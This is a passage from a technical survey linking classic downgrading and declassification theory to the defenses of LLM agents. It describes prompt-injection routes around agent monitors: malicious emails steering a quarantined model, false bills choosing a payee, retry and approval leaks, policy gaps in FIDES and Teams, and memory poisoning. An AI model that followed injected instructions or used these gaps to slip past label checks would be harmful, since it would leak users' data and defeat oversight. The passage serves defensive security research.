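The first rule matches how the military handles paper documents. The second is stricter than that practice, because the military trusts a cleared officer not to copy secrets into an unclassified memo. Landwehr explains that a program does not deserve the same trust, because someone could write one that displays a document and also secretly copies it for the program's author. The \*-property prevents the author from receiving that copy at a lower level, but it also stops a program running at a high level from writing anything to a lower level, even harmless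 data.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, shows how this rule causes problems for a print spooler, a program that holds files until the printer is free. If the spooler and its files all have the highest classification, ordinary users cannot check on their own print jobs. Designers therefore gave each waiting file its owner's level and ran the spooler at the highest level so that it could read them all. But then the spooler could not delete a file after printing it, because deletion counts as writing to a lower level. To let it delete printed files, designers made the spooler a trusted process, exempt from the \*-property.

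Bell and LaPadula had allowed for such cases by including trusted subjects in their model. These are programs relied on not to compromise security even when they break the \*-property. Landwehr objects that the model gives little guidance on which programs qualify, even though declassifying a document or removing its sensitive parts always requires a trusted subject. In *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security* (1981), a guide for developers published three months later, Landwehr adds that virtually all applications need functions that violate the model.

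### What KSOS exempted

The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was an early attempt to turn this research into a usable product. Ford Aerospace began work on it in 1977, aiming to build a provably secure replacement for UNIX on a common minicomputer. A security kernel enforced the flow rules, and an emulator let ordinary UNIX programs run on top of it. Separate programs logged users in, managed printing, made backups and changed classifications. The trusted programs among these were allowed to break one or more of the kernel's rules.

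Ford Aerospace tried to keep the exemptions narrow. UNIX has a superuser, a person who can read any file and stop any program. KSOS instead gave privileges to particular programs, each of which performed one function and had only the privileges it needed. The designers also avoided exemptions where they could. The mail service, for example, needed none because it never had to open a file it was not entitled to read. A program running for the sender read the message and passed it to a second program, which stored it in a new file belonging to the mail service.

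The program for changing a file's classification worked in four steps:

1. It opened the file for exclusive use, so that no other program could read or change it.
2. It displayed the contents to the user.
3. It changed the classification.
4. It closed the file.

This procedure guaranteed that the file the user saw was the file whose label changed. A site could also allow only its security officer to lower classifications. But the exclusive lock kept other trusted programs from scanning the file to help with the decision.

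Despite these precautions, the third group came to more than half of the software written for KSOS. All of this software mattered to security, though not all of it was exempt. The group was this large partly because the designers moved functions such as directory management out of the kernel to keep it small enough to verify. Ford Aerospace reports that the resulting programs were orders of magnitude larger and more complex than similar kernel functions would have been. This split also contributed to the system running about ten times slower than UNIX, when the goal had been no more than twice as slow.

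Some of these tools gave their users more power than they were supposed to have. The system operator's job was to keep the machine running, while the administrator controlled clearances and classifications. But the operator's disk-repair tool could change a file's classification and move blocks of data from one file to another. Ford Aerospace concluded that it should either weaken the operator's tools or stop distinguishing between the two roles.

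Ford Aerospace also regretted giving each privilege to a whole program, since reviewers then had to verify the whole program. The company decided that a program should instead have turned on its privileges just before a critical step and turned them off afterward, so that reviewers could concentrate on those steps.

For some essential services, KSOS inserted artificial delays to limit how fast users could make a trusted program violate the model. The delays capped the rate of a possible leak but not the total that could leak over time.

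### Verifying software that is exempt from the rule

Ford Aerospace and its subcontractor SRI International concentrated their verification work on the kernel. Their tools converted the kernel's formal specification into about 1,800 candidate theorems, which compared a program's security level with the levels of the data it used. If the tools could prove all of them, the specification obeyed the Bell and LaPadula rules. The process exposed several subtle flaws that the specification's writers had missed despite great care.

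The KSOS team verified less of the system than the project's goals suggested. It verified an earlier version of the kernel's specification but never the most recent one, and it did no substantial proofs about the code. It verified none of the specifications for the third group of programs, some of which had no formal specification.

Limited money and time were part of the reason, but the team also had no general definition of a correct trusted process. The exempt programs existed to do some of the things that the model prohibited for ordinary programs, and Ford Aerospace had to treat each exempt program as a separate case.

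Rushby considers this a flaw in the whole approach. The security of such a system depends on its kernel and trusted processes together, but there was no theory for combining proofs about the two. He writes of the combination that "we do not know what it is that we have to prove", and therefore sees no real justification for calling such systems verified.

Rushby thinks the mistake was to impose one rule on every component. A secure printing service has to print the right classification on each job's header page and must never mix parts of two jobs. A general rule about reading and writing expresses neither requirement. Rushby proposes designing a system as if each component ran on its own machine and communicated only through a few specified channels. The kernel would keep the components apart and leave the security policy to them. A component with special powers would then have its own specification,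 which reviewers could check without working out how it bypasses a general rule.

He illustrates this with a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. A component too large to verify receives the user's data and sends it through an encryption unit, but must send packet headers around that unit unencrypted. Rushby places a small program, the censor, on this bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers and not raw user data. The large component could still hide some information in valid headers, but Rushby expects a fairly simple censor to reduce this leak to an acceptable rate. The censor is the only software in the design whose correctness is critical to security. It does much the same job as the code that limits a quarantined model to a fixed set of answers.

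Moving the exempt functions back into the kernel would not have solved the problem either. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) observes that kernels responsible for all trusted functions tend to be large, complex and unstructured.

Honeywell's SCOMP, a system related to KSOS, shows that verifying trusted programs was possible. It was the first system to earn an A1 rating, the highest in the US government's scheme for evaluating secure computers. *Trusted software verification*, a case study, covers the verification of SCOMP's trusted programs. According to the study, researchers knew much less about verifying trusted programs than about verifying kernels.

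### The ACCAT Guard and its watch officer

A guard is a system that controls which messages may pass between two networks with different classifications. The contractor Logicon developed the ACCAT Guard for the US Navy to connect a highly classified system with a less classified one. Messages to the more classified system passed freely. The guard showed each message in the other direction to a Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to declassify it and let it through.

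Logicon built the guard on KSOS, whose kernel allowed information to flow only upward. Every message going down therefore had to pass through trusted processes whose purpose was to get around the kernel's main rule. Designers of a general-purpose system could describe such exemptions as a concession to practical needs, but half of the guard's job required them. Rushby doubts that the kernel contributed much to the guard's security. He quotes Landwehr's observation that verifying these trusted processes had used far more resources than planned.

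Landwehr's guide for developers lists several other guards in progress or planned in 1981. One was a version of the ACCAT Guard for a single operator. Another, for the US Army, had an operator and filtered traffic between terminals and a central computer. A similar guard planned for the Space Shuttle program would have had no operator, so software alone would have decided what to release. Most of these projects were too incomplete for Landwehr to judge their performance.

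The ACCAT Guard went into use. According to Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, KSOS development moved to Logicon in 1981, and the system later ran both the ACCAT Guard and the USAFE Guard for the Navy and Air Force. Its sponsors canceled a version of KSOS for newer computers in September 1988, shortly after the first user had logged in. Perrine mentions no breach of either guard, but the retrospective is short, so the omission is weak evidence that they were secure.

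### Users who confirmed every request

A different form of human review failed in SIGMA, a message system the military tried out at its Pacific command headquarters. Its developers designed it as if it ran on a security kernel, though it did not. A "trusted job" performed necessary operations that violated the Bell and LaPadula rules, and SIGMA asked users to confirm any action that could move information insecurely.

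Landwehr reports that most SIGMA users confirmed every operation without understanding or thinking about the implications, though he gives no figures. Willison expects the same behavior from people who use agents. SIGMA's users were trying to send and file messages, and the confirmation requests interrupted them. The ACCAT Guard gave the decision to a watch officer whose job was to review messages and who saw the full text of each one. This probably encouraged closer attention, although neither Landwehr nor Rushby measured how often a watch officer released something by mistake.

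The experiment also changed how researchers wrote security rules. In *A Security Model for Military Message System*, Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean write that experience with the message experiment and with prototype secure operating systems led them to specify security for the application itself. In their 1984 model, only a user with the downgrader role may lower a classification, and only a user with the releaser role may release a draft message. The message must also record who released it.

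Lowering a classification violates the Bell and LaPadula rules, but trusted programs are permitted to do it. In the message model, it is an ordinary operation with its own conditions, so a reviewer can check whether the software meets them. But the message model's rules cover only message systems, and a printing service or a database would need different ones.

### Integrity rules and their exceptions

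The Bell and LaPadula rules protect secrets but do not keep unreliable data away from important programs. Ken Biba, also at MITRE, proposed integrity rules for this purpose in the 1970s. Landwehr's survey describes several versions:

- **Strict integrity:** a program may read only data whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may write only to data whose integrity is no higher.
- **Low-water mark:** a program may read anything, but its integrity level falls to the lowest level it has read. It can then modify only data at or below that level.

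An agent's context label follows the low-water-mark rule.

KSOS used Biba's strict integrity policy with three levels, for administrators, operators and ordinary users. High-integrity programs made up over half of the software in the third group, and Ford Aerospace found that almost all of them had to violate the integrity rules. For example, the program that checked the file system for damage needed high integrity but had to read data at lower levels. Another program, which gave users access to trusted services, had to run at low integrity to receive messages from ordinary programs, but it also wrote to high-integrity databases.

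Important programs were normally exempt from the integrity rules, because many of them existed to process what less trusted users and programs produced. Ford Aerospace blamed part of the problem on its own design, which had left out Biba's integrity compartments. These could have separated data by function as well as by level. Landwehr cites a paper in which Bonyun judges strict integrity itself too constraining to be useful.

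In *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies* (1985), Earl Boebert and Richard Kain objected to relying on such exemptions. They considered a system in which a program must label every document before it is printed. The labeler reads unlabeled text and produces labeled text that the printing program can rely on. In a system with integrity levels, the labeler therefore reads low-integrity data and writes high-integrity data. The policy forbids this, so the labeler has to be exempt, and the policy no longer limits what it does.

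Boebert and Kain proposed a table that lists which kinds of data each group of programs may read and write. For the printer, it might contain these entries:

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Unlabeled text | Unlabeled text |
| Labeler | Unlabeled text | Labeled text |
| Printing program | Labeled text | Printer |

Every document must pass through the labeler to reach the printer, and no other program can alter the text after labeling. A faulty labeler could still attach the wrong label, so someone has to check its code. But the labeler obeys the same table as every other program and gains no power over unrelated data. This approach is called type enforcement. The LOCK project used it and tried to meet or exceed the requirements for an A1 rating. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, reports that LOCK took seven years to go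 from a research project to a product, the Standard Mail Guard. Like KSOS, LOCK ended up controlling the release of messages between networks.

### Certified procedures for untrusted input

David Clark and David Wilson based their security model on business practice instead of military secrecy. Their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argues that companies worry mainly about fraud and error, and control them by following bookkeeping rules and dividing duties among employees. In the model, users can change protected data, such as account balances, only through certified procedures. Someone must certify that each procedure keeps the data valid, and that person may not run it.

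They also include a rule for untrusted input, such as text a customer types. A certified procedure that accepts such input must convert each possible value into valid protected data or reject it. This is endorsement under a stated condition, and the certifier has to examine what the procedure does with bad input, not just who wrote it or when it runs.

How much the condition protects depends on how valid data is defined. A procedure can check that an account number has the right format and belongs to a real account, but the number alone doesn't show whether the customer owes that account any money. The procedure could therefore accept the false bills that defeated Randori and CaMeL. Clark and Wilson rely on other controls for these cases, such as requiring different people to order goods, confirm delivery and approve payment.

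Certifying every procedure in full takes a lot of work. In 2006, Umesh Shankar, Trent Jaeger and Reiner Sailer proposed a lighter version, CW-Lite, in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*. A developer marks the places where a program accepts low-integrity input and puts a filter at each one. An automated tool then uses the operating system's access rules to check whether low-integrity data could enter anywhere else, but the developer still has to judge whether each filter is good enough. They applied the method to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers.

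### Exemptions limited to one kind of data

Two later operating-system projects made each exemption narrower. In HiStar, which Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues introduced in 2006, programs can create their own categories of protected data. Only a program that owns a category can release data in it, and no superuser can override the labels. By contrast, a privilege in KSOS let a program break one of the kernel's general rules.

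The HiStar paper illustrates the difference with a virus scanner. A scanner has to read a user's private files and download updates from the internet, so a compromised scanner could send the files out. In HiStar, the scanner runs without permission to release anything it reads. A small wrapper program starts it, receives its report and passes the report to the user. The wrapper needs careful review because it can release the user's data. The much larger scanner does not have to be trustworthy for the files to stay private, but a compromised scanner could still report that an infected file is clean.

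Flume, which Maxwell Krohn and colleagues published in 2007, brought similar controls to Linux. They adapted an existing wiki so that most of its code could handle private pages, but only a small separate part had permission to release them. This made a mistake in the rest of the wiki much less likely to expose a private page.

### Perl's taint mode

Endorsement has also been an everyday feature of the Perl programming language. In taint mode, Perl marks data from outside the program, including command-line arguments, environment variables and file contents, as tainted. It stops the program if tainted data would affect certain operations, such as running a system command or deleting a file.

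Programmers usually remove the mark by matching the data against a pattern and extracting the part that matched. For example, a programmer who expects a username can write a pattern that accepts only letters and digits. Perl treats the extracted text as safe on the assumption that the programmer chose the pattern carefully.

Perl does not check that assumption. A pattern that matches any text also removes the mark, though Perl's manual warns programmers against using one. Nobody has to approve the pattern, and a program can contain any number of these endorsements. However, each one appears in the code, where a reviewer can look for it.

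Like other taint trackers, taint mode mostly ignores implicit flows, so untrusted data can determine which of two fixed commands runs even if the programmer never wrote a pattern to untaint that data.

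## Rules for safe downgrading and how agent designs measure against them

A system with a downgrader violates noninterference by design, so its builders need another way to state what it guarantees. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed several rules that restrict the route information takes, how much of it gets out, or an attacker's influence over its release. Most published agent designs follow some of these rules and break others.

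### A route through a named downgrader

In *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT* (1987), Haigh and Young define a policy that lets information pass between two parts of a system only through named intermediaries. In a 1992 paper on noninterference, Rushby adopts their definition, argues that their theorem for proving that a system satisfies it is incorrect, and supplies a new one.

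Suppose that a secret process H may affect a downgrader D, and D may affect a public observer L, but H may not affect L directly. Under an ordinary lattice, permission to flow from H to D and from D to L implies permission to flow from H to L. Intransitive noninterference drops that implication. Goguen and Meseguer's definition strikes out every command from H and requires L's view to stay the same. The intransitive version strikes out only those commands from H that no later command from D follows. Writing ipurge(*w*) for what remains of a sequence *w*, it requires, for every *w* and every user *u* of L,

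output(*w*, *u*) = output(ipurge(*w*), *u*).

If H issues h₁, D issues d, and H then issues h₂, ipurge removes h₂ and leaves the sequence h₁ d. L may learn about h₁, because D could have passed it on, but must learn nothing about h₂.

For an agent's integrity, H is outsiders' text, D is the code that checks a quarantined model's answer, and L is the planner. Willison's fixed categories follow the rule as long as outsiders' text can influence the planner only through the checking code. CaMeL's retry loop breaks the rule. The code that censors error messages is a kind of downgrader, but an email that makes a program fail still causes a retry, and no named component controls whether that influence gets through. Agent libOS closes a different route around the downgrader. Messages between its agents keep their labels and must satisfy limits on what the receiving agent may accept, so, as Zhang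 points out, one agent cannot act as an implicit declassifier for another.

Intransitive noninterference does not limit how much the downgrader D releases. Once D has acted, everything that H did earlier may reach L, so D complies whether it passes on one bit or a whole mailbox.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles*, sort the rules for releasing information by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Intransitive noninterference restricts only where release happens. The bit budgets in *Trident* limit what is released, and a rule that sealed bids stay secret until an auction closes restricts when.

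They also propose tests for the definitions. Under one test, conservativity, a definition should count a program with no declassification as secure only if the program satisfies noninterference. LLMbda passes, apart from what an observer learns from whether a run finishes, because its main theorem applies to every program without an endorsement. Explicit secrecy, which FIDES is designed to provide, fails because it ignores implicit flows. A reviewer who found no exceptions in a FIDES run therefore could not conclude that the run was free of leaks.

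### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, address who controls the release of secrets. They compare an active attacker, who can alter untrusted data, with a passive one, who only watches. Declassification is robust if the active attacker learns no more than the passive one. A program that meets this condition may still release secrets, but an attacker cannot make it release more or different ones.

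Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line violation:

```
p = u * s
```

Here *p* is public, *u* is untrusted and *s* is secret. If *u* starts at zero, a passive attacker sees only zero, but an active attacker can set *u* to 1 and read *s*.

According to *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017), an attacker can interfere with a release by affecting either the data a program releases or its decision to release anything. A robust program has to prevent both, but many useful programs cannot. Even a password checker releases a result that depends on the attacker's guess. *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic) therefore defines a weaker property that lets a program endorse an untrusted input, which can then have a limited effect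 on what the program releases.

The one-line program also shows a weakness in the typed answers that FIDES allows. In that program, *u* needs only two values, 0 and 1, to control the release of a secret of any size. Similarly, a policy that accepts an untrusted yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit would let an outsider decide whether the agent sends a confidential file. The planner could still release any amount of data, because the type limits only how much information the outsider can pass to the planner. A developer could avoid this by accepting such answers only for calls that already pass the confidentiality check.

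### The rules called robust in FIDES and Teams

Costa and colleagues say that enforcing their basic rule on consequential actions, without their confidentiality rule, gives a form of robust declassification. The claim is fair for flows that the labels track, because the basic rule covers both the choice of tool and its arguments, so an attacker cannot use those flows to affect either the decision or the data.

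It does not extend to the policies they tested. P\* protects the decision to send a message but not the choice of recipient. In a trusted context, it releases the message to people whom the message's label excludes without checking the arguments, so it would allow the attack on Bob's address. An attacker who changes the address receives the whole document, although one who only watches learns nothing about it.

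The sample Teams policy has the same gap. Microsoft says it enforces robust declassification because a prompt injection cannot trigger a release. The policy's code allows the message if the integrity label of the whole call is trusted. It also looks up who may read the message, but never checks the integrity of the message or of the channel's identifier. Their labels can differ from the call's, as they do in a sample call in the same post. This should rarely matter in GitHub Copilot CLI, because the context is labeled untrusted as soon as a tool returns an outsider's text. But in an agent that keeps such text in variables, as Agent Framework does by default, a trusted planner could send a channel a message shaped by an outsider.

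When the context is untrusted, the Teams policy requires the user's approval before releasing anything to new readers. Robustness then depends on the user's judgment of a release that an attacker may have proposed.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Robust declassification does not restrict endorsement, so a program can evade it by endorsing an attacker's data just before a release. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer they both trust, and each bid carries a label that keeps it secret until both agree to release it. The auctioneer endorses Alice's bid and broadcasts it in protected form. Bob cannot read it, but he can compute with it, so he submits Alice's bid plus one. The auctioneer endorses that bid too and then reveals both, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

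Their remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Bob could not read the value he submitted, so the auctioneer must reject it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn a ciphertext into one with a related meaning without decrypting it. Under the combined rule, data that an attacker can influence but not read can never be endorsed or declassified.

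Kanniwadi and Myers restate these properties as comparisons between attackers. A program has a property if a limited attacker could reproduce everything that any real attacker achieves. They use "maul" to mean changing data as a function of other data, as Bob does, instead of supplying a new value outright.

| Property | What the limited attacker cannot do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Read program data or alter it |
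| Robust declassification | Alter data |
| Transparent endorsement | Read program data or maul it |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Maul data |

These definitions also compare the program's trusted outputs, so robust declassification in this sense still prohibits attackers from influencing actions. An agent that creates a calendar event at an outsider's request would violate it even if the event revealed nothing. The rules for FIDES and Teams are robust at most in the older sense, which compares only what attackers learn.

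Prompt injection against a quarantined model can be a form of mauling. When the model reads an outsider's email together with private ones, an instruction in the outsider's email can make the model's answer depend on the private text in a way the outsider chose, even though the outsider cannot read that text.

The detailed labels that Costa and colleagues describe would be enough to detect this. If *W* is the set of people who could have written a value and *R* is the set of people allowed to read it, the value is safe to endorse under this rule only if

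*W* ⊆ *R*.

Suppose that a user, U, has emails from A, B and C, and that only the sender and U may read each one. An answer drawn from all three has writers {A, B, C} and readers

{A, U} ∩ {B, U} ∩ {C, U} = {U},

so the agent must not endorse it. An answer drawn from A's email alone has writer A and readers A and U, and it passes. In the meeting task, the planner could therefore ask about each email in a separate query. This would also stop one sender from suppressing another's request. Some tasks would be harder to split, such as asking one model to compare two suppliers' confidential offers. That arrangement recreates the auction, because one supplier's text could make the model report a price just below the other's.

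Costa and colleagues do not propose this check, and they tested with a two-level integrity label that does not record writers. The check also would not have stopped the false bill that defeated Randori and CaMeL. Whoever wrote the bill knew the account number in it, so endorsing the number would be transparent. The rule protects against values computed from data that the supplier cannot see, but a supplier can provide false information without using such data.

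*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses "nonmalleable" for a different requirement than Cecchetti and colleagues, who use it for a rule about which endorsements to allow. The paper addresses the case where an agent rewrites a malicious page as a note in its own memory, after which the text looks like the agent's own. The design propagates labels strictly through memory. It ties a note's authority to its original source, and rewriting cannot raise that authority.

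### What endorsement can release in LLMbda

Garby and colleagues prove that endorsement in LLMbda cannot weaken confidentiality. They treat each label as a pair (*i*, *s*), with *i* for integrity and *s* for confidentiality. Endorsing a value changes its integrity to the level the program requests and leaves its confidentiality unchanged, so an untrusted secret becomes trusted but stays secret. Their insulated noninterference theorem applies to an observer who ignores integrity. For this observer, two runs that differ only in secrets satisfy the same guarantee as in the main theorem, regardless of which untrusted inputs an attacker supplies or what the program endorses.

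The proof works for any split of the labels into two independent parts. Swapping the parts gives a declassification command that leaves integrity unchanged. If the protected part covers the whole label, endorsement has no effect and the theorem reduces to ordinary noninterference. If the protected part is empty, endorsement has no limits and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The theorem covers labels only inside the program, so it cannot prevent a disclosure by a tool that accepts secret data as long as the data is trusted. The protected mail tool in Garby and colleagues' reminder example requires a trusted subject and body but allows both to be secret. If a quarantined model combined private notes with an outsider's text and the program endorsed the result, the tool would accept it as a message body. The text would keep its secret label in the simulated outbox, which satisfies the theorem,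 but a real mail server would deliver it to a recipient whom the outsider might have chosen.

With such a tool, confidentiality depends on integrity. This is why robust declassification uses integrity to restrict what can be declassified, and transparent endorsement uses confidentiality to restrict what can be endorsed. The immediate bank transfer in Randori avoids this dependence by checking separately that the recipient may read the amount, subject and date, so an endorsement cannot help a secret pass that check.

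Garby and colleagues' restricted command, `robust_endorse`, has a different purpose from transparent endorsement. It blocks chains of endorsements but does not ask whether whoever supplied the data could read it. They do not characterize formally what the command achieves, and they explain the difficulty with two short programs, simplified here:

```
if endorse(u1) then endorse(u2) else nothing
endorse(if u1 then u2 else nothing)
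```

Consider a program in which an attacker's value decides whether a second endorsement happens, and another that always performs exactly one endorsement. Both return the same value with the same label, so no definition based on final results can distinguish them. Another approach would require that an observer of trusted data learn something new only when an endorsement happens. Garby and colleagues believe that this fails for programs with random choices. Such a program could endorse an encrypted value, which reveals nothing at the time, and release the key later, which would let the observer read the value. They therefore show only that adding the endorsement command leaves their existing theorems valid.

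This problem predates language-model agents. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) describe defining what security remains once a language allows declassification and endorsement as a continuing challenge. Cecchetti and colleagues' original definition records each endorsement as an event in the run, so it rejects an auction program that contains an unsafe endorsement even if the program always returns zero. Kanniwadi and Myers avoid this by comparing attackers, but their language has no random choices.

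### Releases tied to one message

A system can also limit a release by tying permission to a particular message. Dongol compares two kinds of approval in an agent that repeatedly reads an email and then sends a reply that its user, Alice, has approved. In the first, her approval covers the next use of the mail tool. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. In the second, her approval covers the exact arguments of the call, so the agent can send only her reply.

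Dongol proves that the second version adds no leak for an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages, but it does add one for an attacker who can also time them. If the private data equals the approved reply, the injected call goes through one step early, and the attacker learns that the two match. This reveals much less than the private data itself would, though an attacker could test guesses through repeated attempts.

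Agent libOS requires a person to approve each release of data, and each approval works only once. The approval covers one payload, one recipient and one requesting agent, and it applies only to specific versions of the source data, its labels and the rules in force. The source data keeps its labels after the release.

This binding covers all four of Sabelfeld and Sands's questions, but it does not make the release robust. Agent libOS has no trusted plan, so an injected instruction can determine the payload and when the agent asks to release it, and only the person asked can block the release. Dongol's result does not apply because it requires a plan that the agent fixed before reading untrusted text.

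### Exceptions that a reviewer can find

Advocates of information-flow control have long argued that explicit downgrading makes review practical, because a reviewer can concentrate on the commands that endorse or declassify data. Kanniwadi and Myers give this argument a formal basis. They consider an attacker who can alter untrusted data and read public data throughout a run. If a program passes their type checker, this attacker can achieve no more than one who can only supply new values as the program endorses them and read values as the program declassifies them. They checked the result in Rocq, a proof assistant.

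The result holds only if a system tracks all other flows and restricts its downgrading commands as nonmalleable flow requires. FIDES does not track all other flows. Garby and colleagues complain that a reviewer of a FIDES run cannot tell whether a value passed as an intended exception or as a real leak. LLMbda tracks all flows inside its programs and marks each endorsement, but it permits endorsements that are not transparent, so the result does not apply to it directly.

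The table applies the four questions to the main relaxations. E means the design states the answer explicitly in a policy, program or record. I means the answer is implicit, and a reviewer has to work it out from how the system behaves. N means nobody can audit the answer, because the system records no decision or gives no reliable reason for it.

| Relaxation | What | By whom | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
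| Untrusted arguments under P1\* in FIDES | Any argument (I) | The developer who chose the policy (E) | The tool's policy (E) | While the context is trusted (E) |
| Release to excluded readers under P\* or the Teams policy | Any message (I) | The planner, presumably as the user intended (I) | The tool's policy (E) | While the context is trusted (E) |
| Typed answers in FIDES | One of *n* answers (E) | The planner, if the developer's policy accepts the type (E) | The tool's policy (E) | Any number of times (I) |
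| Typed answers in *Trident* | One of *n* answers (E) | The administrator who set the budget (E) | The reference monitor (E) | Until the budget runs out (E) |
| Control flow that FIDES does not track | Whatever the choice of tools reveals (N) | Nobody (N) | Any later tool call (I) | At any time (I) |
| Retries in CaMeL | One bit per attempt, plus any influence through error messages (I) | Nobody (N) | The loop outside the interpreter (I) | After each failure (I) |
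| Dropping inputs judged to have had no influence | Any influence the estimate missed (N) | The method that estimates influence (E) | Any model response (I) | Whenever the method drops an input (E) |
| Endorsement in Randori | Whatever value the program extracts (I) | The planner, before it reads real data (E) | A command in the program (E) | When the program reaches the command (E) |
| User approval in Agent Framework | One call, possibly without its text on display (I) | The user (E) | The blocked call (E) | After a policy violation (E) |
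| Release in Agent libOS | One payload for one recipient (E) | A person (E) | The point of sending (E) | Once (E) |

The two rows with nobody in control list flows that a monitor misses or that run outside it, so a reviewer has no downgrader to check. Most of the other designs record who permitted an exception and where, but are less clear about what information may pass.

### A downgrader that reads the attacker's text

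Boebert and Kain's labeler and Rushby's censor are fixed programs. An attacker may choose their input but cannot change how they process it, so a reviewer can check the code against a specification. In agents, a language model often extracts the value, and text it reads can change how it treats the rest of the query.

Dongol's model of the dual-LLM pattern assumes that the attacker chooses the function this component uses to produce its answer, and that the function may use everything in the query, including secrets. Let *s* be the private data in a query and *x* the attacker's text. A fixed extractor returns *d*(*x*, *s*) for a function *d* that a reviewer can read. A hijacked model returns *f*(*s*) for a function *f* that the attacker picked, restricted only by the type of the answer. If *s* has *m* possible values and the answer is yes or no, there are 2ᵐ such functions. The type still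 limits the answer to one bit, but the attacker decides which fact about the private data that bit reveals. This assumption overstates what most attackers could do, because real models will not follow every injected instruction, but a reviewer has to make it unless there is a reliable bound on the model's behavior.

One can argue, however, that the quarantined model is not a downgrader, because it has no authority, no tools and no way to change a label. Ordinary code checks the type of its answer, and before reading any data, the planner sets where that answer may go. Garby and colleagues' results support this argument for plans that contain no endorsement. Even if an attacker fully controls a model, its code cannot get past the label checks in the tools, provided that the labels and checks are correct.

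The argument is convincing about who permits a release and where it happens. It is also enough for a category tag, since the designer has already accepted every value on the list. It is much weaker for an account number. The planner has the authority to endorse the number but never receives it, and the code that carries out the endorsement cannot check whether the number is right. The model that reads the bill determines who gets paid, even though it has no authority. Separate queries for each outsider's text would stop attackers from choosing functions of other people's data, but an attacker who wrote the bill could still choose the payee.
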